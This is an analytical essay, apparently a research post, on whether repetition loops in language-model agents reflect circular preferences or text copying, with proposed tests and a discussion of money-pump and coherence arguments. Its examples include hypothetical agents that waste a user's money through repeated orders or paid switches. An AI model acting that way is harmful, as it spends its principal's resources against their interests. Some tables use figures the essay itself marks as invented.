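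An effect can be hard to see when probabilities are close to 100%, so it helps to convert them to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 97% is larger than one from 30% to 50% (1.3 against 0.8), although it is smaller in percentage points.

Gumaan ran a version of this test on small models with failed calls, and found that a second and a third copy of the call raised its probability further. Because a neutral reply might read as encouragement, Gumaan also compared reports of failure with reports of success. In each of the six models, switching between the two changed the call's log-probability by less than 3 nats, whereas having the call in the context raised it by 9 to 22 nats.

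In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with an agent choosing among ten buttons with different average payoffs. They wrote histories of random presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, pressed the most frequent button in the history 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

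These histories included the payoffs, so the outcomes weren't neutral. The larger model also had a different reason to repeat itself, because it favoured the best button it had tried so far. When it played by itself for 50 presses, it tried only about 65% of the buttons on average, even though it reasoned before each press. An agent like this can press one button over and over without copying or having circular preferences.

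A probability that doesn't rise with more copies isn't evidence of a preference, because some errors recur without copying, as in the star-graph experiments of *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* A rise doesn't prove copying either, because after five changes without a complaint, the agent may infer that the user approves of them.

A proposed variant, which uses a history that runs backwards, should give a clearer answer. The tester writes a record in which the agent went from X to Z, then to Y, then back to X. An agent that copies will tend to switch from X to Z. An agent with the circular preferences above likes X better than Z, so it should refuse that step and switch to Y as before. Because the two explanations predict different moves, the tester doesn't have to judge how large a rise is large enough.

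### Changing the words

If the agent is copying strings, the loop should weaken when the harness replaces the quoted commands and explanations with a description, such as "the program has gone from X to Y to Z and back five times". A loop caused by circular preferences should continue, because the description keeps everything relevant to the choice. When researchers ran this test, descriptions worked well in Gumaan's small models but did no better than quotations in Qwen3-8B.

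A summary can also stop a loop caused by circular preferences, because an agent that reads that it has gone round five times may notice the waste. To guard against this, the tester can put the same summary in both versions and add the quoted commands to only one. Deleting the history is a poor substitute, because it removes information as well as text.

Renaming the libraries is a stricter test of whether the agent cares about the options or only continues a string. The tester could rename X, Y and Z to Amber, Birch and Cedar and keep the code and documentation the same. The old names should stay in the history, because changing them there too would recreate the repeating pattern, which the model could copy just as easily. An agent that is only copying will then tend to write a name that no longer works, or do what it would have done without any history, whereas an agent that wants the faster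 library will switch to Birch.

The tester must state how fast, large and easy to maintain each library is, because a new name would hide both the old string and anything the model may have learned about the real library in training. The tester must also count actions rather than strings, so that a switch to Birch counts as a switch to Y. Gumaan used a similar rule when counting repeats, treating two calls as the same if they differed only in the order of their named arguments.

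Renaming the options might not stop all copying. Yan and colleagues found that repeating words makes them more probable even when other words in the sentence change, so an agent might keep copying a format such as "replace the current library with the next one on the list". Shuffling the list would help rule that out. Renaming options in the middle of a loop is still a proposal. Chawla and colleagues used random labels when they compared models' preferences, but they asked about each pair separately.

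### Asking in a fresh context

The tester can ask each question in a new conversation, where the agent has no earlier rounds to copy. Each time, the tester describes two of the libraries and asks which one the program should use. Covering all three pairs in both orders takes six questions. The invented answers for the copying case are close to evenly split and fit a ranking of Y, then Z, then X. Those for the preference case form a cycle.

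In the preference case, the proportions around the circle add up to 2.69, well above the limit of 2 for any mixture of consistent rankings. If the tester asks about each pair 100 times, the standard error of the total is about 0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess. The circle should appear in each order of presenting the options, not just in the average.

This is the test researchers have run most often on language models, but they have not applied it to an agent caught in a loop. Even when a circle appears, its cause can be uncertain. Chawla and colleagues list three known ways a chooser with orderly underlying preferences can produce one. The chooser may compare options on several qualities, the noise in its choices may be correlated, or it may draw on several rankings. They modelled the third, and acknowledge that their method can't separate it from correlated noise. They say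 that models behave *as if* they had several rankings, but don't claim to have found any inside the network.

Comparing several qualities is the most natural explanation in the library example. Suppose the libraries have these scores, where higher is better:

| Library | Speed | Ease of maintenance | Small size |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

An agent that decides each pair by the quality with the largest difference will choose Y over X for speed, Z over Y for maintenance and X over Z for size. Each reason is true, and the agent never has to change its mind about what matters. But its choices form a cycle, and if it also pays for each switch, a trader can exploit it. An agent that added up the scores would find all three libraries equal, at 6 points each, and have no reason to pay for a switch.

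A fresh question may differ from the choice the agent faced in its loop. An agent could rank the libraries consistently for a new program and still dislike whichever one it is using. So the tester should also ask about each switch directly, first for a program that already uses X, then for one that uses Y, then for one that uses Z.

### Raising the price

Condition four for a preference cycle was that the agent would pay for every step. To test this, the tester can charge for each switch out of a budget that the agent needs for the rest of its task. Suppose a switch is worth $v$ credits to the agent and costs $c$, and that $s$ measures how noisy its choices are. A standard model of noisy choice then gives the probability of switching as

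$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v-c)/s}}$$

With $v = 5.5$ and $s = 2.5$, the agent switches 90% of the time when switching is free, 55% of the time at 5 credits and 14% of the time at 10. If the agent is copying, the price should make little difference, since the earlier commands are in its context whatever the price.

The notice about the price adds new text, which could disturb the copying. A notice of the same length that gives a price of zero would control for that. The agent may also not care about credits, which the tester can check by offering it an obviously pointless purchase. Testing several prices is better than testing one, because an agent with strong preferences might well pay 10 credits.

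Even a clear response to the price doesn't show that preferences are circular. Someone redialing a busy phone line would also give up if each call cost enough. The price test shows whether the agent weighs what a step costs, and the fresh comparisons show whether its preferences are circular. Using prices to sort loops by cause is a proposal.

### Entropy and hidden states

Duan and colleagues found that when a reasoning model is deep in a repetition loop, nearly every token is certain and the model's internal activity is almost the same from one round to the next. In the library example, the best place to look for this certainty is the explanation before each command. There are many ways to say that Y is faster, but an agent that is copying rather than choosing will give almost all the probability to the wording it used before. The command is much less informative because, once the agent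 has decided, there are few ways to write it.

Certainty about the action is weaker evidence of a repetition loop than certainty about the wording, because an agent can become certain of its action without being locked into a particular text. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) had Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, choose repeatedly between two buttons and write a thought before each press. They estimated the entropy of its choice by sampling 25 replies at every step. Even when both buttons gave the same average reward, the entropy fell quickly and the agent settled on one of them. In one run, the wording of the thought still influenced the choice at step 4, but by step 17 the agent chose the same button however the thought continued.

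Hidden states, the model's internal activity at each token, have a similar limitation. Duan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on repeated text and ordinary text, and these distinguished loops from normal reasoning with over 99% accuracy. But a preference cycle might resemble either kind of text. Hidden states should also be somewhat similar whenever an agent returns to the same program with the same library. The tester would need access to the model's internals to compare the agent's activity in round five with its activity in the same situation after a different history.

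### Why temperature decides little

It is tempting to raise the temperature and conclude that the agent was copying if the loop stops. But randomness breaks up any loop in which the winning option has only a small lead. Suppose that each switch has a lead of $d$ in score over the one alternative, and that the agent makes the choice with a single token. At temperature $T$ it then completes a round of three switches with probability

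$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}\right)^3$$

| Lead of each switch | Greedy decoding | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (a near-tie) | 100% | 17% | 14% |
| 2.2 (a clear preference) | 100% | 73% | 42% |
| 6 (a well-established copy) | 100% | 99% | 86% |

The copied loop is the hardest to stop in this invented example, but it might be the easiest early on, when the lead is still small. So a loop's response to temperature is some evidence of how large the lead is, but very little evidence of where the lead comes from. A real example comes from the star-graph experiments, where a higher temperature ended loops that did not depend on copying.

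Raising the temperature may also not change the decision. Rahn and colleagues raised it step by step in the task with two equal buttons, and the agent kept settling on one button until the temperature was so high that it could no longer write valid commands. Random variation in the wording of the agent's thoughts had little effect on the action that followed.

### Lost memory, program faults and sensible retries

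An agent may also repeat itself because it no longer has a record of what it has done. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the training of agents that work in a computer's terminal. The harness was supposed to summarize the history when it got too long, but the requested summary didn't fit in the space available, and 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated work they had completed, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

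Counting turns would not have been enough to identify the cause, because in the main training run tool calls per task roughly doubled, from 10.4 to 20.7, while the agent was improving. Yang and colleagues recommend checking what the agent still remembers after each summary. In the library example, the tester could restore the missing record. If the agent then says that it has already tried Y and stays where it is, lost memory is the likely cause. If the cause were copying, restoring the record should make the loop more likely to continue, because the agent would have more to copy.

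Sometimes the fault is in the program around the model. Suppose a review step sends every change back to the agent with a request for improvement, with no limit on the number of reviews. The agent has to change something each time, and may cycle through the same three libraries for lack of alternatives. The tester can check for this by replacing the model with a script that always answers "no change needed". If the program keeps requesting improvements, neither copying nor preferences are needed to explain why it doesn't stop. The fix is to limit the number of reviews or add a rule for accepting a change.

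Repetition can also be sensible. If an unreliable server lets the agent install Y only 30% of the time, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. The log may show the same command five times, or it may show the agent switching to another library and later trying Y again. The tester can rerun the task with a server that always works, or with one that always fails and reports this. A sensible agent stops in the first case because it has succeeded and in the second because it has no reason to continue. Qwen3-8B showed a tendency of this kind in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

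### When a decision starts the loop and copying sustains it

An agent might make its first few switches because of circular preferences and the later ones mainly because the earlier commands are in its context. Someone who tested only the end of the log would then find copying and miss how the loop began. The tester should cut the log at an early round and a late one and run the same tests on both.

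The formula for the price test can be extended to show what to expect. Let $k$ be the increase in log-odds that comes from earlier copies. If the two influences simply add up, the log-odds of the next switch are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{v-c}{s} + k$$

Suppose that $v$ and $s$ are as before, that $k$ is 0.2 in round 2 and 6 in round 8, and that describing the history removes the whole effect of copying. These are again invented values:

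| What the tester does | Switch to Y in round 2 | Switch to Y in round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 92% | over 99% |
| Charges 10 credits | 17% | 99% |
| Describes the history | 90% | 90% |
| Describes the history and charges 10 credits | 14% | 14% |

In round 2, the price alone stops most switches. By round 8 it has almost no effect, which looks like pure copying. But describing the history doesn't end the loop either, because the preference that started it is still there. Only making both changes together reveals both causes. A tester who tried them one at a time in round 8 might wrongly conclude that neither copying nor preferences mattered.

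Nobody seems to have run this combination on an agent, but researchers have tested a loop at different points. In the problem about divisibility by 22, the teacher model escaped the loop under greedy decoding when it took over early, but not when it took over late.

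## If both loops waste resources, why does the cause matter for coherence arguments?

An agent stuck in a repetition loop can lose as much money as one with circular preferences. Suppose an office agent orders a printer cartridge and then, because the order is now in its context, orders eleven more. If someone asked it in a fresh context whether the office should buy one cartridge or twelve, it would answer "one" every time. The agent has wasted money by its own standards, but its preferences aren't circular.

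### The premise that copying fails

Applied to a preference cycle, the coherence argument goes like this:

1. An agent strictly prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C.
2. For each option it prefers, it would pay at least a little of something it values.
3. It takes each step because it prefers the result.
4. In some situation, these steps leave it with A and less money, although it could have kept A for free.
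5. A sufficiently capable agent would not lose money in this way.
6. So a sufficiently capable agent will not have circular preferences.

A repetition loop doesn't satisfy premise 3. The agent placed the twelfth order because its context contained eleven others, not because it preferred twelve cartridges to eleven. It still lost money, but the loss is no reason to expect its preferences to change, since it could avoid the loss by copying less, without changing any of them.

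Premise 2 comes from *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. He assumes that an agent who strictly prefers one option to another would pay at least a small amount to get it, because an agent who never paid for anything could escape the pump. He also requires that the agent know in advance what it will be offered, since losing to someone with more information needn't be a sign of irrationality. He gives similar arguments for the other conditions of expected-utility theory, in which an agent ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability.

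Coherence arguments reason from circular preferences to avoidable losses. Treating every wasteful loop as incoherence would require the reverse inference, which these arguments don't support. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes how attackers can induce repetition to run up a provider's computing costs, so a system can be exploitable without having circular preferences.

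### If preferences are only patterns of choice

Someone might object that premise 3 adds nothing, because preferring an option just means choosing it. Economists call preferences defined this way "revealed preferences", and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that many machine-learning methods rely on the same idea. On this view, a model that keeps writing a sentence prefers to write it.

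Even so, the repetition loop isn't a preference cycle. The model that got stuck on the lunar crater wrote the same sentence every time, so its choices fit a ranking with that sentence at the top.

A loop of three sentences seems harder to rank, because the model writes B after A, C after B, and A after C, just as the travel agent switches hotels. But each choice follows a different history, and a theory that considers only behaviour has no obvious reason to ignore that. Let $h^*$ be the whole history that the agent produces. It maximizes the utility function

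$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For any history of behavior, there is a utility function which that behavior maximizes. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah concludes in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that being coherent doesn't imply pursuing goals in any ordinary sense.

If a utility function can rank whole histories, the copying model counts as coherent, but so does everything else. The travel agent that pays for every switch maximizes a function that ranks its own history of fees and hotels above all others. If no behaviour could count as incoherent, we couldn't use the claim that capable agents will become coherent to predict what they do.

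To solve this, Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. Hotel A after a full circuit then counts as the same as hotel A before it, apart from the missing money, and the money pump works again. But this rule depends on a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, and someone who holds that preferences are only patterns of choice can't get that judgement from the choices.

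The objector could instead include the choices an agent *would* make in other circumstances. This view is more plausible, but it restores the distinction between the two loops, because they lead to different choices once the history is removed or reworded.

Ignoring this difference leads to odd conclusions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a common way to infer preferences, which assumes that the probability of a choice $c$ is

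$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta\, U(c)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent acts on its utilities. Suppose that the office agent orders a cartridge 30% of the time when its context contains no earlier orders, and 97% of the time after five. With $\beta = 1$, the utility of ordering another cartridge, compared with stopping, is $\ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.8$ at first and $\ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.5$ later. According to this method, the agent wants another cartridge more with each one it buys. These preferences are consistent, but they are a poor guide to what the agent would choose if someone asked it how many cartridges the office needs.

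Some philosophers reject revealed preference altogether. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2023) defines a preference as a comparison of options that takes in everything the agent considers relevant. It is uncertain whether language models make such comparisons, but a model that repeats a random string is very unlikely to be making one.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) of the research group AI Impacts defends coherence arguments against Shah in a way that also makes the cause important. She describes an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something worse than it had for $5. An observer could say that the assistant likes agreeing to offers. But if it wants its user to have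 a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change.

Grace argues that coherence depends on the agent's internal preferences as well as its behaviour, so a record of behaviour that could be coherent may still come from an agent under pressure to reform. She also accepts that the arguments don't obviously apply to something with no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. A model that is only copying may have no preferences beyond such a tendency.

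### Training punishes waste of every kind

Pressure towards coherence can come from outside the agent. Grace lists three routes: an agent may correct its own preferences, the process that produces it may select for more coherent agents, or coherent agents may outcompete others. Developers who train an agent to finish tasks using few resources will penalize a loop whether it comes from copying or from circular preferences. The objection is that the cause hardly matters if more training reduces the waste.

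It matters for what is left once the loop has gone. The remedies differ a great deal in this respect:

| Remedy | Tendency to copy | Circular preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Block repeated strings as the model writes | Stays, but the software overrides it | Stay |
| Train the model to give repeated sentences a lower probability | Weakens | Probably stay |
| Stop the run after three identical actions | Stays | Stay |
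| Train the model to follow one ranking of A, B and C | Probably stays | Go |
| Reward finished tasks and charge for every step | Probably weakens | May go, or may only stop showing |

A sampler such as DRY, which penalizes tokens that would extend a repeat of earlier text, might leave a preference-driven loop running. If DRY stopped the travel agent from repeating the same booking command, the agent could reword the command and still switch hotels. Training methods such as DITTO, which teach a model to make repeated sentences less likely, contain nothing that would change which hotel an agent prefers.

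Most improvements reported so far are of this kind. For example, the Jais team's large reduction in loops helps users. But the training singled out copied tokens, so the reduction is very weak evidence that the models moved closer to maximizing expected utility.

Training on outcomes is a better case for the objection. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a completed booking and loses 0.02 for each step. It loses 0.6 points for thirty wasted steps, whatever caused them. Reinforcement learning makes better-scoring runs more likely, so it should reduce both kinds of loop. It also at least partly answers the point about whole histories. An agent could in principle value going in circles for its own sake, but this training would steadily penalize the wasted steps.

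It is harder to predict *how* the travel agent's behaviour would change. It might stop preferring A to C, learn never to return to a hotel it has left, or learn to finish the booking after two changes. All three end the loop and earn the same reward, but only the first removes the cycle of preferences. If the agent has only learned not to go back, its answers would still form a cycle when a tester asked about each pair of hotels in a fresh context.

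Outcome training also responds only to what happens during training. If the tasks never let the agent go from C back to A, its circular preferences never waste resources, so training creates no pressure to change them. If copying causes nearly all the loops in training, it also receives nearly all the penalties.

It is still an open question how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. Some people still prefer $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, an example Gustafsson uses to introduce one of the conditions of expected-utility theory. The second pair of gambles is the first with both chances multiplied by two-thirds, which would not change an expected-utility maximizer's preference. But developers can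 change a model much faster than evolution changes people, so we can infer little from humans about how quickly AI agents could become coherent.

Grace expects an agent under such pressure to end up much like its former self, but less conflicted. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls might settle on twelve. This is plausible when preferences conflict, but a model that loops because it copies text has no such conflict to settle, so removing its loops needn't make it pursue anything more consistently.

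### Would a capable system see the loop coming?

Another objection is that the agent is the whole system users deal with, including the model, the sampler and the harness. The model may be prone to copying, but a capable system would detect the loop and stop.

This is largely right about repetition loops. A harness can detect them by counting identical actions, and inserting an instruction to conclude got most of the looping reasoning models described earlier to finish. If the agent is the whole system, and that system reliably stops such loops, then the agent doesn't have them. But a similar defense against the money pump, which philosophers have studied for decades, doesn't reliably protect an agent with circular preferences.

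Suppose the travel agent holds a room at hotel A and knows that it will receive three offers in a row: B for A, then C for B, then A for C with a small fee. Write A⁻ for hotel A minus the fee. As before, the agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and it prefers A⁻ to C because the fee is small. It can reason backwards from the last offer:

1. At the last offer, it would give up C for A⁻.
2. So if it accepted C at the second offer, it would end up with A⁻. It prefers B to A⁻, so it would refuse.
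3. So if it accepts B at the first offer, it will keep B. It prefers B to A, so it accepts.

The agent switches once, pays nothing and stops. Its preferences are still circular, but its foresight has protected it.

Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that a persistent trader can get around this defence. In a simplified version of his scheme, the trader makes three offers in total and repeats any offer the agent refuses. Reasoning backwards now leads the agent to accept all three, including the one with the fee. The scheme's weakness is that the agent has to predict its own choices at points it could reach only by making a mistake, and it is unclear why the agent should trust itself to be rational after a mistake.

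Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by asking for the fee first. The agent again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

1. Pay the fee and keep A (that is, take A⁻).
2. If it refused, exchange A for C.
3. If it refused again, exchange A for B.

The agent would take B at the last offer, because it prefers B to A. So at the second offer it is choosing between C and B, and would take C. At the first, it is choosing between A⁻ and C, so it takes A⁻. It has paid for a room it could have kept for free by refusing every offer. With a longer series of offers, the same reasoning can cost an agent more than a million dollars, provided one-cent differences don't change its preferences.

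In this scheme, which is one of the strongest money-pump arguments, the agent never loops. It pays once and stops, so a harness that blocked repeated actions wouldn't help.

Foresight would also do little to help a model that is copying, but for a different reason. To reason backwards, an agent needs to know what it will be offered, predict what it would choose, and let that prediction determine what it does now. A copying model may have the information and still not act on it. In Gumaan's tests on small models, an instruction not to repeat a failed call didn't measurably reduce the probability of repeating it. Answer thrashing in Claude Opus 4.6 is probably not copying, but it also shows that a model can recognize a mistake without being able to stop making it.

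Foresight could stop a repetition loop only if something connected the model's prediction to its next action, such as a monitor that interrupts the run. In a preference cycle, by contrast, the agent's foresight works, and in the scheme that charges the fee first, it leads the agent to pay.

### Memory, and whether there are coherence theorems

The agent in these schemes reasons only about what it can still get. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability, the assumption that options no longer available don't affect whether a choice is rational. An agent that remembered its earlier options might do better by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers and then sticking to that plan.

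Philosophers call this resolute choice, and many of them doubt that it makes circular preferences rational. At the last offer, the travel agent would have to keep A although it prefers B. Gustafsson argues that acting against one's own preference in this way is irrational, and that changing one's preferences to fit the plan only confirms that something was wrong with the original ones. Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute agent can't be exploited, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness. He also questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational.

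Memory protects an agent much better when its preferences are incomplete than when they are circular. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, gives the example of someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. The person still can't rank them when a dollar is added to the egg, so they aren't simply indifferent. They might trade the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar, and so lose a dollar without having a circular preference.

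Thornley proposes a rule to prevent this: never choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Someone who gave up the egg would then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. The rule never requires them to act against a preference, because they don't prefer that option to the album.

Thornley's proof of this assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive. The scheme in which the fee comes first shows why. Once the travel agent has refused A⁻, the rule bars it from taking C, which it likes less than A⁻. Once it has refused C, the rule also bars it from taking B, which it likes less than C. It therefore keeps A and avoids the fee, but it has to turn down B, which it prefers to A. Unlike an agent with gaps in its preferences, an agent with circular preferences has to act against them to get the rule's protection.

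The example is part of a broader argument against the idea that capable agents are mathematically bound to maximize expected utility. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" to support this idea, but Thornley finds that none of the theorems they cite proves it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function if and only if they meet four conditions, and is not about losses. The complete class theorem does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

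Critics reply that the theorems are real and do bear on how capable agents behave, and that "coherence arguments" always referred to a broader family of arguments, including ones about training. Gustafsson raises a more specific objection to rules like Thornley's. If an agent doesn't prefer the album to the cheaper egg, it is hard to see why choosing the egg at that point would be irrational, whatever it turned down earlier. Thornley answers that predictions about AI depend on what advanced agents will do, not on what rationality requires, and that an agent with incomplete preferences has good reason to follow a rule that has no downside for it.

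Thornley seems to be right that the theorems don't prove the prediction without further assumptions about memory, planning and training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that developers could deliberately build tools whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't fit a single utility function. But the case against strict cycles is stronger than the case for complete preferences. The scheme that charges the fee first doesn't require an agent that can rank everything, and Thornley's rule doesn't let an agent with circular preferences avoid the scheme without giving something up.

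Memory can both prevent and cause loops in a language model agent. To follow Thornley's rule, the agent needs to know which hotels it has turned down, but the context that records this also contains the commands it might copy. A summary that describes the past choices without quoting the commands could support the rule and make copying much less likely. But if the harness shortened the history and left out the rejected hotels, an agent that was safe with its full history could lose money.

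### What a count of loops measures

A benchmark that reports how often agents go in circles is useful for estimating wasted time and money. As a measure of incoherence, it can be wrong about both the level and the trend. Here are invented results for two agents, each with 10,000 runs:

| Cause of the loop | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1,600 | 60 |
| Lost records, program faults and other causes | 300 | 100 |
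| Circular preferences | 100 | 140 |
| All loops | 2,000 | 300 |

Loops caused by circular preferences have become 40% more common, even though the overall rate of loops has fallen from 20% to 3%. Someone looking only at the overall rate could mistake this for rapid progress towards coherence. For the older agent, the overall rate is also 20 times the rate of loops caused by circular preferences.

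Such a rise could happen without any change in what the agent prefers. An agent that gets stuck copying early in a run may never get to act on circular preferences, so fixing the copying would give it more chances to do so. The number could also rise if the agent became more decisive.

The overall loop rate is just as uninformative when circular preferences disappear. If they cause 1% of loops and the overall rate is 20%, removing them lowers the rate to 19.8%. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, which is too large to detect that drop.

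Counting loops misses some incoherent agents. An agent with enough foresight may switch once and stop, or pay a single fee to keep what it has. To measure incoherence, a benchmark would have to present the same choices in fresh contexts and include tasks where an agent with circular preferences would pay without repeating anything.
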